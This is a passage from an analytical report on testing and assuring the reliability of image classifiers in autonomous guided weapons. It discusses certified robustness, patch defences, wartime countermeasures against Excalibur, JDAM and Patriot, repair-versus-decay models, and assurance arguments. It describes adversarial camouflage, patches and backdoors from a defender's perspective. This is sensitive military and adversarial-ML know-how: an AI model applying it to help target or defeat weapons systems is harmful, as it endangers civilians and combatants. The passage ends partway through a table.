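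The guarantee holds because an enemy's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a short distance. The old and new clouds overlap, so the classifier can't answer very differently on them. Cohen and colleagues worked out which arrangement of wrong answers would hurt the defender most. It puts them all behind a flat boundary in the direction of the move. Even then, after a change of length d, the candidate label's share is at least:

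Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

If σ = 0.25 and all 10,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.8. A change of length 0.5 could lower the majority to 88%, and lowering it to half would take a change of at least 0.8.

Unlike in the acceptance test, random sampling can give a worst-case guarantee here because the defender adds the noise. The noisy copies come from exactly the distribution that the theorem assumes, they are independent because a computer generates them, and the classifier stays the same throughout. The enemy can choose the picture but not the noise. The guarantee would no longer hold if the enemy could predict the noise, for instance because every weapon reused the same stored set. For each image, there is also a chance of up to 0.1% that an unlucky sample produced too large a radius.

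### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated limit will alter the label. Subtracting it from 100% gives an upper bound on the adversarial error rate for those images and allowed changes, while a red team's successes give a lower bound. The test images are a sample, so the figure doesn't apply to trucks or weather that the sample left out.

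Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained to be easy to verify, and the table shows four of them. For each network, the verifier was given 10,000 images and had 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Task and network | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
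| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 steps of 255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 steps of 255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 steps of 255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1 step of 255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The undecided images make the networks hard to rank. At 2 steps, the standard network's adversarial error rate is between 27.4% and 34.0%, and the wide network's is between 25.4% and 39.7%. The wide network may be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower.

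A guarantee also greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. At 8 steps, the network with a proof gets 57.19% of them right, compared with 93.68% for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, whose accuracy under attack nobody has proved. For a weapon, this could mean misidentifying many more civilian trucks in exchange for protection against changes that an enemy who can use paint wouldn't bother to make.

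Smoothing also loses accuracy on unaltered pictures as the certified radius grows. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that got 67% of unaltered pictures right. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44% because the classifier needed more noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eases this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, its certified accuracy was 16% to 20% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods of this kind, and it took about 60% more computing than standard smoothing.

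### The time a certificate takes

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports a time of 53 seconds using 10,000 copies. A weapon flying at 100 metres a second would travel more than 5 kilometres in 53 seconds, so its maker would have to certify test pictures in a laboratory beforehand.

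The weapon would still have to classify many noisy copies of each picture in flight, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the original network. A vote with 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues only 0.15 seconds, but it was undecided for 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies this fell to 1%. An enemy can cause more undecided votes with a change just inside the certified radius, and an undecided vote is enough to save the truck if the weapon then holds fire.

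Researchers have found faster methods, but some weaken the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy copies with a calculation and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small, low-power computers. The paper argues that the formal guarantee still holds, but the calculation treats the network as roughly linear around each picture, and the radius could be too large where that approximation is poor.

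*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cuts the computation from 2,000 runs of the network to 51 in one setting, but it limits only the average error and gives no guarantee for each input. That limit presumably holds only for inputs like those used to set it, so it would share the weakness of the random-sample estimate. The paper reports, however, that its method withstood one attack designed to break smoothing.

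### Certified changes beside real paint

Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. They could certify only 12% of pictures against changes of length up to 3, and physical changes are far larger. If a sticker covers 2% of a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and changes each of the roughly 3,000 brightness values there by half the full range, the length of the change is 0.5 × √3,000, or about 27. If a truck fills a quarter of the picture and new paint changes each of its values by a fifth of the range, the length is about 39.

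More noise can't close this gap. To certify a change of length 27 with 100,000 copies that all agree, σ would have to be about 7, seven times the full brightness range, and no classifier could find a truck in such a picture. A higher-resolution camera doesn't help much either. Larger pictures tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but the sticker also covers more pixels, so the length of the change it makes grows at about the same rate.

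### A certified label can be wrong

The main objection to certificates, even those with a large radius, is that they cover only a stated mathematical set of changes. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a researcher at the Australian defence research organisation DST Group, argues that certificates may therefore give users a false sense of security. A certificate measures how far an image is from the nearest change of label, so a classifier that called every truck military would get a certificate on every picture. The certificate doesn't show that the label is correct or that nobody has already tampered with the image.

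A laboratory tester knows the right label and can discard certificates for wrong answers, but nobody does this in combat. If an enemy's paint has already pushed the image across the model's decision boundary, the weapon may be relying on a wrong label with a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing which changes can't succeed, and they recommend withholding certificates from anyone without trusted access to the model.

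The guarantee does not cover decoys or spoofing, which can defeat the weapon without changing the classifier's answer. The specification can also be wrong. If the training labels count army ambulances as military trucks, a verifier can prove that the classifier will keep making that mistake under any small change to the input.

Cullen and colleagues are right about what a certificate means, but their argument is stronger against relying on certificates in the field than against using them in an acceptance test. They accept that the label will stay the same if the attacker is known to stay within the limit. For a guided weapon, the harder problem is that an enemy has no reason to stay within it.

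### Certificates for patches, camera movement and sensor errors

Some researchers have responded by certifying models against changes that look more like real attacks. The most developed work covers patches. It usually assumes, as *CertMask* (2025) does, that the attacker can put anything inside one small square anywhere in the picture, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how much the brightness inside the square changes.

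A defence called PatchCleanser runs the classifier on copies of a picture, each with a different part masked. The masks are chosen so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. If the answers disagree, PatchCleanser adds a second mask. When the patch has caused a wrong answer, adding the mask that hides the patch changes the answer, which exposes it as wrong. The defence certifies a picture if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser correctly classifies 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and certifies 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

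PatchCleanser's performance depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. On German road signs, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of pictures against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. After the researchers trained the networks on masked pictures, it certified 53.5% with one network and 60.0% with another. Each picture took 666 runs of the network, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of the 630 pairs of masks.

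Patch certificates are the closest match to a sticker on a truck, but they apply only if the sticker fits inside the assumed square in the camera image. They don't cover netting over the whole truck, and if the truck is small in the image, a mask big enough to hide the sticker may also hide the truck. Larger patches are also harder to certify. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that its method's certified accuracy fell almost linearly as the patch grew.

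Certificates for camera movement are much further from practical use. One set of problems in the 2026 verification competition concerns whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. The example movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A weapon flying at 100 metres a second travels 0.01 millimetres in a ten-millionth of a second.

Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on every version within a limit. This allows large, realistic changes, but the guarantee is only as good as the network that generates them. A tester could build a similar generator for camouflage, though it would probably miss materials absent from its training pictures.

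Guarantees can cover sensor errors more easily when the network takes a few measurements instead of a picture. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. Verifiers check whether the estimate stays within bounds when between 2 and 16 inputs are wrong by 5% to 40%. A buyer could ask for the same kind of proof that a weapon's guidance program tolerates a position error of up to 30 metres. The proof would cover ordinary faults and weak interference, but not a spoofer who shifts the position by 500 metres.

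### Limits on what the classifier can trigger

Designers can also restrict when the weapon strikes, in case an enemy fools the classifier. It might strike only inside an area that a planner has approved, or only if radar also detects a vehicle. Such rules can be enforced by ordinary code, which is much easier to check than a neural network. They apply whatever label the classifier gives, so they still limit the weapon when paint, a backdoor or an unforeseen trick fools the classifier.

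Verifiers can also help with small learned controllers. The competition includes nine control tasks with two to six variables, in which the verifier must prove that a system starting in a safe state never leaves the safe range. The proof covers every state within the stated bounds instead of a small region around each test example. It depends on an accurate model of how the system moves, and a vehicle's motion is easier to model than everything a camera might see.

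These limits reduce the damage from a wrong label but don't correct the label. A weapon confined to an approved area can still hit a civilian truck there, and one that needs a radar detection can still hit a decoy with a metal frame. A rule about location also depends on the weapon's estimate of its position, so spoofing can defeat it. A fuel limit is harder to defeat, because a weapon that can fly only 20 kilometres can't hit anything farther away, even if its satellite receiver gives the wrong position.

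## How countermeasures wear down reliability after fielding

Because of the countermeasure cycle, a failure rate measured before a war can be out of date within months. A weapon's reliability over a whole war depends heavily on how fast each side adapts.

### Radar and foil strips

By 1943, German air defences used radar to direct guns, searchlights and night fighters towards British bombers. British scientists had found that strips of foil cut to half the radar's wavelength reflected its pulses so well that a cloud of them could hide an aircraft. Britain kept the strips secret for over a year, partly because it feared Germany would copy them.

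The Royal Air Force first dropped radar-jamming foil strips over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. A test of the German radars three weeks earlier, however accurate, would not have predicted how they performed that night.

Germany changed its tactics within weeks, sending fighters to hunt by eye over the burning target or to fly along in the bomber stream. It then fitted its night fighters with a new radar that the existing strips hardly affected, because its wavelength of about 3.3 metres was several times longer than the old radar's. On the night of 30 March 1944, Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, though bright moonlight and a long straight route also helped the defenders.

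In July 1944 a German night fighter landed at a British airfield by mistake. British engineers examined its radar, which Germany had taken months to field, and within about two weeks bombers were dropping longer reflective strips that worked against it.

### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS and inertial sensors, and its results in acceptance tests can be compared with its results in war. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes trials in Arizona in early 2014. The Army required 90% reliability, and the shell achieved an estimated 97%. It also met its accuracy requirement of 10 metres with and without GPS jamming. The Army approved full production that June.

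Ukrainian crews fired nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells between December 2022 and August 2023. *Russia Counters Some U.S. Weapons in Ukraine* (Gall and Golovin, 2024) reported on this in the *New York Times*, and Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives the figures. Confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% in early 2023 to 7% in July and 6% in August. The cost of each hit rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but the drop in the hit rate implies a ninefold rise, so the figures are probably rough.

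The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments that describe a similar fall, from over 50% to under 10%, and attribute it to Russian jamming. The assessments relied on observers seeing where shells landed, but observers missed many of the impacts, and crews fired far fewer shells later in the period. Missed impacts could explain part of the fall, but they could explain all of it only if observers overlooked about nine in ten of the August hits. A bigger problem for the jamming explanation is that guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

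The speed of the decline is also uncertain. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, written evidence to the US Congress, Patt (2024) says the hit rate fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks and credits the figure to Jack Watling of the British defence institute RUSI. Defense One (2024) quotes Patt as saying the same fall took "a matter of a few months".

None of this shows that the 2014 test was badly done. The testers included jamming, which a random sample of peacetime conditions would have left out. But they could only use the jamming they had, and Russia had nine more years to develop and deploy its own. The test also measured whether shells worked and how close they landed, which isn't quite the same as a confirmed hit. Ukraine may also have received other versions of the shell.

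### Guided bombs and drones

American JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones, went through more of the cycle in a single year. According to the Ukrainian assessments, they surprised Russia when they arrived in February 2023. Within weeks, jamming had lowered their success rate, and bombs were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Ukraine reported the problem, and in May the United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant guidance system. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July.

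A repair can fail because it is designed for the countermeasure the owner has already met. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* explains that a receiver can ignore signals from the direction of one jammer, but that Russia could respond by protecting a target with several jammers. Even so, JDAMs hit their targets more than 60% of the time for much of 2023, so repeated repairs seem to have kept the weapon useful.

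Another American bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90% of the time in the same assessments. Ukraine had received it only in November 2023, and the assessments end in April 2024. Ukrainian officials expected that the weapons still working would lose their effectiveness within a year. A ground-launched version of the bomb did badly from the start, for reasons that included jamming, tactics and logistics.

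Drones with learned terminal guidance would be a closer match to the truck classifier. They use a trained network to follow a target over the last stretch of the flight, when jamming may have cut off the pilot. Most public figures are claims about how much they outperform drones that a pilot steers all the way. No published series seems to show whether the advantage lasts.

The closest evidence is about drone software in general. Patt reports that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had about 50% efficiency, while units that depended on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20%. This fits the idea that fast repair matters, but units with their own programmers may also have better pilots and equipment. Patt doesn't define efficiency or say what period the comparison covers.

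### Patriot interceptions

The 2025 decline in interceptions by Patriot, an American air-defence system, is much harder to interpret. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* notes that Patriot's algorithms are tuned to particular weapons. A missile that flies differently can therefore make the tuning out of date. The Moscow Times (2025) reports a *Financial Times* analysis in which Ukraine's interception rate fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September. The London-based Center for Information Resilience compiled the data from Ukrainian air force reports.

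The US Defense Intelligence Agency blamed Patriot's difficulties on Russian improvements that let missiles manoeuvre and change course, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. But the agency's statement appeared in a report covering April to June. If the changes were already making Patriot less effective by then, they don't easily explain why the interception rate was still 37% in August and collapsed only in September.

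A longer series makes the fall look less dramatic. RUSI's *Iskander* uses counts by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk of Russia's Iskander missiles and, until September, similar North Korean ones:

| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Shot down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

On these figures, the summer interception rate was unusually high, and October returned to the spring rate. The summer rate also depends on two attacks in which Ukraine shot down 25 of 35 missiles. Without them, it would have been 29%. Ukraine shot down nothing in 36 of the 50 summer attacks. As with the rounds that shared one jammer, the number of attacks is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of missiles.

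RUSI thinks a steeper flight path or better decoys could plausibly explain the latest decline, and doubts that larger salvos caused it. Many missiles were also aimed at places that none of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries protected. Interceptors were scarce too, and The War Zone's *Pentagon’s Ability To Supply Ukraine With More Patriot Interceptors Questioned By Congress* quotes a report that Ukraine had as few as 16 left at the end of June 2025.

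In November 2025, a Ukrainian general told Janes that Patriot's manufacturers were working with Ukraine on intercepting the upgraded missiles. The interception rate may not be enough to tell whether they succeed, because a missile that nobody shoots at lowers the rate however good the software is. The Libertarian Institute's *Ukraine Has Not Fired a Missile Interceptor in Six Weeks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 CNN spoke to crews whose launchers had not fired for six to ten weeks.

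### A model of decay and repair

A simple model shows how the speed of each side affects reliability. Suppose the guided weapon with the truck classifier works 90% of the time until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and 10% of the time afterwards. Suppose also that a countermeasure is equally likely to appear at any moment, and takes three months on average. The chance that none has appeared after t months is e^(−t/3), so the expected reliability is:

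R(t) = 10% + 80% × e^(−t/3)

This gives an average reliability, across possible wars, of 67% after one month, 39% after three and 21% after six. In any one war, the weapon works either 90% or 10% of the time, and after three months there is a 63% chance that it is at 10%. A planner who assumed a steady 39% and fired more weapons to compensate would usually fire too many or far too few.

Now suppose the owner can always repair the weapon and restore it to 90%. If M is the mean time to a countermeasure and D is the mean time to a repair, the long-run average is:

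(90% × M + 10% × D) / (M + D)

With M at three months and D at one month, the average is 70%. Repair time here includes everything from the first unexplained miss to the day the last weapon has the new software. Changing the starting reliability and the repair time gives:

| Reliability before a countermeasure | Repair time | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | One month | 70% |
| 100% | One month | 78% |
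| 90% | One week | 84% |
| 80% | One week | 75% |
| 90% | Six months | 37% |

Over a long war, a weapon that starts at 80% reliability but takes a week to repair would do better than one that starts at 90% and takes a month. For the second weapon, cutting the repair time from 30 days to about 17 would help as much as raising its acceptance test score to 100%, and cutting it to a week would help more.

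Software fixes can take anywhere from hours to years. When Russia jammed the Starlink satellite network in Ukraine, SpaceX restored service within hours with a software update, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon not prepared for software updates at the speed of war* (2022). Patt says that a new block of software for the F-35 fighter can take years to plan, test and deliver.

The conclusion depends on countermeasures being frequent. If they took five years to appear on average, cutting the repair time from a month to a week would raise the long-run average by only one point, from 89% to 90%. Raising the starting reliability from 90% to 99% would add nine points. A buyer who expects either a short war or an enemy that adapts slowly should still care most about starting reliability.

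### Is the rate constant?

The assumption of a constant rate affects the timing of the loss more than its long-run size. With the same mean of three months, expected reliability after one month is 45% if countermeasures tend to come early and 83% if they tend to come late. (These figures use the formula for the red team's changing success rate, with k at 0.5 and 2.) The long-run average is 70% in both cases because it depends only on the mean times.

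But the mean isn't constant either. DOT&E noted in 2014 that earlier versions of Excalibur had worked well in Iraq and Afghanistan. At a constant rate of one countermeasure every three months, Excalibur would have had practically no chance of staying effective from then until 2023. The time to a countermeasure seems to count from when a capable enemy first faces the weapon, and it is probably shorter the more often that enemy sees the weapon used. Years of good results against weak opponents are therefore little evidence of how long the weapon will stay effective against a strong one.

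The Ukrainian data are too rough to determine the rate. If the Excalibur hit rate was falling exponentially towards 5%, a fall from 55% to 7% between January and July would imply a mean time of about two months, while the fall Patt reports, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, would imply about ten days. Patt's figures for how long a radio in Ukraine lasts before it needs reprogramming or replacing also differ, from about three months in the written evidence to three weeks in a quote in Defense One. In the model, shortening that time from three months to three weeks lowers the long-run average from 70% to 43%.

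Excalibur's decline was also more gradual than the model's sudden drop. Online.UA reports that Russia placed jammers around fixed targets such as headquarters, so shells could fail in one area and still work in another. The model fits a single stretch of the front better than a whole country.

### What retraining restores

Engineers repair a jammed radio by reprogramming it, for example to use a different waveform, whereas they repair a classifier by retraining it. If the enemy has found a netting pattern that hides its trucks, the classifier's owner collects pictures of trucks under that netting, labels them and adds them to the training data. Training then adjusts the classifier until it recognises the trucks by features that the netting doesn't hide.

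Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, tracked an image classifier through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. According to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), they first trained a network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%. They then attacked other pictures with two standard directed searches, one that takes a single step and one that takes many small steps. They counted the network's mistakes on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures, retrained it on that mixture, and attacked again, for around 30 rounds. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered and improved.

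They also tried to predict this course. One set of formulas, which engineers normally use to predict how many bugs remain in a program, tracked the total number of mistakes. It worked better when it took account of conditions such as the strength and mix of the attacks. Another estimated how much accuracy would change in each round:

accuracy now = accuracy last round + predicted change

The best version calculated the change from the attack and retraining conditions, including how they interacted. A buyer could use such a curve to judge whether repairs are keeping up with attacks, which a single test score can't show. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of the field, presents the study as an accelerated test, which applies more stress than normal use so that failures appear sooner.

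The attacks in the experiment varied in strength but always came from the same two methods, so each round of retraining prepared the network for the next attack. An enemy would instead switch to a new method, which makes the countermeasure cycle hard to win. The recovery is encouraging evidence that retraining works against a known kind of attack, but it can't show how long the repair would last.

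*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) shows what can happen when the attack changes. It tested MaMaDroid, a program that detects malicious Android apps, and one attack fooled the original detector every time. After retraining on examples of that attack, the detector resisted 80% of attempts, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary apps. After retraining on two other kinds of attack instead, it resisted 41% of attempts in one case and 0% in the other.

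Retraining may also restore only part of the loss. When the Dutch researchers at TNO retrained their vehicle detector on generated camouflage, it regained less than half of the accuracy it had lost to real camouflage. If every repair of the guided weapon recovered that share, the weapon would work about 45% of the time between countermeasures, and its long-run average would be 36% instead of 70%.

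Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) propose designing defences from the start so that a developer can update them as new kinds of attack become known. That seems a better goal for a weapon than resistance to one fixed set of changes, though the owner then depends on learning about new attacks quickly.

### What an update does to the old evidence

The 2,995 clean trials of the truck classifier apply to the version that was tested. Retraining can change any of the network's weights, so a version that has learned to recognize military trucks under netting might start to mistake civilian trucks with tarpaulins for them. Pan and colleagues therefore treat each retraining as a repair that has to be tested, and warn that earlier evidence stops being valid when the model changes.

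The old evidence doesn't become worthless, however. The new version can be wrong on a picture only if the old version was also wrong or the two versions disagree. This gives a limit on the new natural error rate:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of pictures on which the versions disagree

The owner can compare the old and new versions on many pictures because finding disagreements doesn't require labels. If the versions agree on 30,000 random pictures, the 3/n rule limits disagreement to 0.01%. Adding this to the old version's bound of 0.1% gives a bound of 0.11% for the new version, with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%, because either bound could be wrong. If they disagree on 0.5% of the pictures, the bound rises to roughly 0.6%, and the owner should look closely at those pictures. This method covers only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show whether the update has created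 a new weakness to attack.

The owner could also rerun the test on the original 2,995 pictures, which might take only minutes, but the evidence gets weaker with each reuse. Suppose the maker produces 20 retrained versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test, so if the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Versions tested on the same pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance. But a maker who studies the mistakes and retrains to remove them makes the problem worse, because the pictures then effectively become training data.

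New live trials avoid this problem but take time, during which the weapon in the field still doesn't work. War on the Rocks (2025) describes large trials of networked weapons as complex, costly and slow. If a month of trials follows each one-month repair, the long-run average falls from 70% to 58%. Skipping the trials can be worse if a bad update makes the weapon attack civilians. The model leaves out that harm because it counts only whether the weapon works.

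It makes sense to test first for the most dangerous errors. At 100 trials a day, 299 clean trials on civilian trucks would take three days and support an upper limit of 1% on the rate at which the weapon attacks them. The owner could also test the weapon against the new netting during those three days and leave the full 2,995 trials until later. The rules on reapproval determine whether the owner may field the update in the meantime.

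### Where the comparison with electronic warfare breaks down

Countermeasures to learned systems may keep working after the weapon is repaired more often than jamming does. When Germany changed its radar's wavelength, the old strips stopped working for a clear physical reason. Attacks on learned models often transfer between models, so there is no similar reason to expect an old camouflage pattern to fail against a retrained classifier, or even a competitor's. If the old pattern still worked after 30% of attempted repairs, and each further attempt took another month, the long-run average would fall from 70% to 64%.

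Excalibur, JDAM and the rockets that Ukraine fired from HIMARS launchers all relied on GPS, so Russian jamming affected all of them. A buyer can avoid that dependence by choosing a weapon with different guidance, such as a missile that compares the ground below with a stored map. It is harder for a buyer to tell whether two classifiers share a weakness, because networks of different designs can learn the same one from similar pictures.

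A countermeasure spreads faster when the systems it targets are identical copies. Truck classifiers with the same software give the same answer to the same picture, so a pattern that fools one will fool them all under the same conditions. Mass-produced radios also share weaknesses, but a jammer protects only the area it covers, and Russia had to build and move enough of them. An enemy can send a camouflage pattern to every unit in a message, although the units still need paint or netting. A learned system may therefore decline faster than Excalibur, which reportedly declined over several months.

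Pan and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents running the same model tend to fail together, so engineers shouldn't multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often they all fail at once. The same caution applies to a fleet of weapons that share a classifier. The modeled weapon is under repair a quarter of the time. If half the fleet used a different classifier and the enemy had to defeat each one separately, both halves would be down at once only 6% of the time. Attacks that work on both classifiers would reduce this benefit, and the owner would have to test two systems after every update.

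Software also lets both sides move faster. An owner can send out a retrained network much faster than Germany could fit new radars, but an enemy with a captured weapon can search for its next countermeasure on a computer. If both sides become ten times faster, the long-run average stays at 70%, because it depends only on the ratio of the owner's time to the enemy's.

Testing time doesn't shrink in the same way. With a countermeasure every three months and a one-month repair, adding a week of trials to each repair lowers average reliability only from 70% to 67%. If both sides become ten times faster and the trials still take a week, the average falls to 48%. The owner would also have to test about ten times as many updates, roughly 30 a year instead of three, to match the pace it could keep without the trials.

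## Arguments that combine random tests with worst-case evidence

A buyer of the truck classifier may have a failure rate from random trials, a red team's report and a few certified bounds, and has to turn them into one decision about fielding the weapon. The obvious method is to add the failure rates, weighted by how often each applies:

F = (1 − q) × N + q × V

F is the overall failure rate, N is the natural error rate, q is the share of encounters that the enemy shapes, and V is the failure rate in those encounters. V depends on the attacks the enemy actually uses, so it can be lower than the adversarial error rate, which covers every allowed change.

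Suppose q is 20%, N is 0.1% and V is 40%. Ordinary encounters contribute 0.08 percentage points and attacked ones contribute 8 points, for a total of 8.1%. If the maker cuts the natural error rate N tenfold, the total falls only to 8.0%. Halving V instead would reduce it to 4.1%.

The two contributions are equal when q = N / (N + V), which is 0.25% here. If the enemy shapes more than one encounter in 400, attacks cause most of the failures, and the 2,995 clean trials measure only the rest.

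### What goes wrong with each term

The enemy sets q, so no peacetime test can estimate it. F always lies between N and V, and q determines where. If the enemy puts netting on 80% of its trucks instead of 20%, the failure rate rises from 8.1% to 32% with no change in the weapon. Intelligence about the enemy's stocks of netting might narrow the range, but an enemy that sees netting work will presumably produce more.

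Even a correct q can be misleading, because the enemy will protect its most valuable trucks first. If the 20% of trucks under netting carry 80% of the missiles, the failure rate per missile is also 32%. False negatives and false positives also need separate calculations, because an enemy that hides its own trucks raises the rate of false negatives but leaves the danger to civilian drivers roughly unchanged.

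The figure for V usually comes from a red team and covers only the attacks that team tried. If the team fooled the classifier on 40 of 100 random trucks, an equally capable enemy could succeed at least 32% of the time, with 95% confidence. The result sets no upper limit, so even with q fixed at 20%, the total could be from 6.5% to 20.1%.

The terms also affect one another. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, trained a ground robot's traffic-sign detector in the ordinary way and then again with adversarial training. Mean average precision on ordinary test images fell from 98.8% to 80.1% with adversarial training, and from 99.0% to 52.0% for one-way signs.

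Suppose robust training halves the truck classifier's V to 20% but raises N to 5%. The total is 8.0%, almost the same as before, although the classifier now gets 50 times as many ordinary trucks wrong. If the enemy shapes only 5% of encounters, the same training raises the total from 2.1% to 5.8%, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on a guess about q.

### Assuming the worst

A cautious buyer can assume that the enemy always attacks with the most damaging allowed change, which requires no information about the enemy's habits. F then equals the adversarial error rate for that set of changes, and an enemy that stays within the set can't cause a higher failure rate. This assumption makes most sense when a single failure would be intolerable, such as a strike on the buyer's own troops, and when a certified bound covers the changes that matter.

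The worst-case failure rate depends almost entirely on which changes the buyer allows in the test. If the buyer allows only tiny pixel edits, the rate has little to do with war. If the buyer allows everything an army could do, including parking the truck in a barn, every classifier fails 100% of the time. Suppose a $50 net defeats one classifier, while defeating another takes a $50,000 pattern for each truck. Any buyer would prefer the second, but both can have a worst-case failure rate of 100%.

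Dong and colleagues would measure the share of inputs that fail instead of the worst case, but that share is a poor guide when an enemy can search for the failures.

### Weighting attacks by likelihood and cost

The buyer can instead estimate how likely the enemy is to use each attack, given its cost and difficulty, and average the success rates:

| Attack | Share of the enemy's attacks | Success rate | Contribution to V |
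|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | 75% | 32% | 24 points |
| Printed pattern | 20% | 55% | 11 points |
| Backdoor | 5% | 100% | 5 points |

The contributions add up to the 40% in the first example. The best argument for weighting is that it keeps the buyer from spending most of its budget on exotic attacks when a cheap net would do more damage. Weighting also fits how the US military handles other dangers. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, adapt a military safety standard that defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and probability.

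But unlike mechanical faults, an enemy's choices respond to the defence, so weights from before a repair can't be used to predict the failure rate after it. Suppose the maker retrains the classifier so that netting never works. Under the old weights, V would fall to 16%. But if every unit that used netting switches to printed patterns, V rises to 57%. The enemy probably preferred netting because it was cheap, so the repair does make protection more expensive, and some units may go without it.

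Rough weights are probably good enough for deciding what to test first, but they are a poor basis for accepting a system, because a capable enemy will look for the attacks that the buyer thought too unlikely to matter.

### Treating the choice as a game

Game theory treats the enemy's choice as a reply to the buyer's. It has been the prevailing way to model attacks on machine learning since research on adversarial classification in 2004, according to *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). Suppose the maker can train one version of the classifier against netting and another against printed patterns, with these failure rates:

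| Version | Enemy uses netting | Enemy uses printed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against netting | 10% | 60% |
| Trained against patterns | 40% | 20% |

An enemy that knows which version it faces will pick the attack that works better. The buyer's best single choice is then the version trained against patterns, which fails at most 40% of the time. The buyer can also field a mixture, with a share x of the weapons trained against netting. The enemy gains nothing from choosing either attack when both work equally often:

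10x + 40(1 − x) = 60x + 20(1 − x)

This gives x = 2/7, and the fleet fails 31% of the time against either attack. The game is useful because it accounts for the enemy's reply and shows how much a mixed fleet lowers the failure rate, here by about nine percentage points. It assumes that the enemy cannot tell which version a particular weapon carries.

The main objection is that solutions of this kind usually assume common knowledge, where both sides know each other's options and payoffs, and know that the other knows them. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020), a review of the field, considers that assumption hard to maintain in security. A wrong estimate can also eliminate the benefit of a mixed fleet. If printed patterns actually defeat the netting version 90% of the time, the mixed fleet fails 40% of the time against them, which is no better than the worst case for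 the pattern version alone.

An alternative, adversarial risk analysis, drops the assumption of common knowledge. The defender models the enemy's decision and assigns probabilities to the enemy aims and costs it doesn't know. This brings back some of the guesswork, though intelligence services may find aims and costs easier to estimate than the exact mix of future attacks. Both kinds of model omit attacks that nobody has thought of.

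### An assurance argument for the truck classifier

An assurance argument lets the buyer keep different kinds of evidence separate. Its best-known form is the safety case, in which a developer argues that its system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where it will be used (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Britain's defence ministry used much the same idea in 2007.

The top claim for the weapon might be that this version of the classifier is good enough to select trucks in a named region, against an enemy with stated means, until a listed event ends the approval. Six narrower claims could support it. The table shows them for a classifier that has done well in every test:

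| Claim | Evidence | Where the evidence stops |
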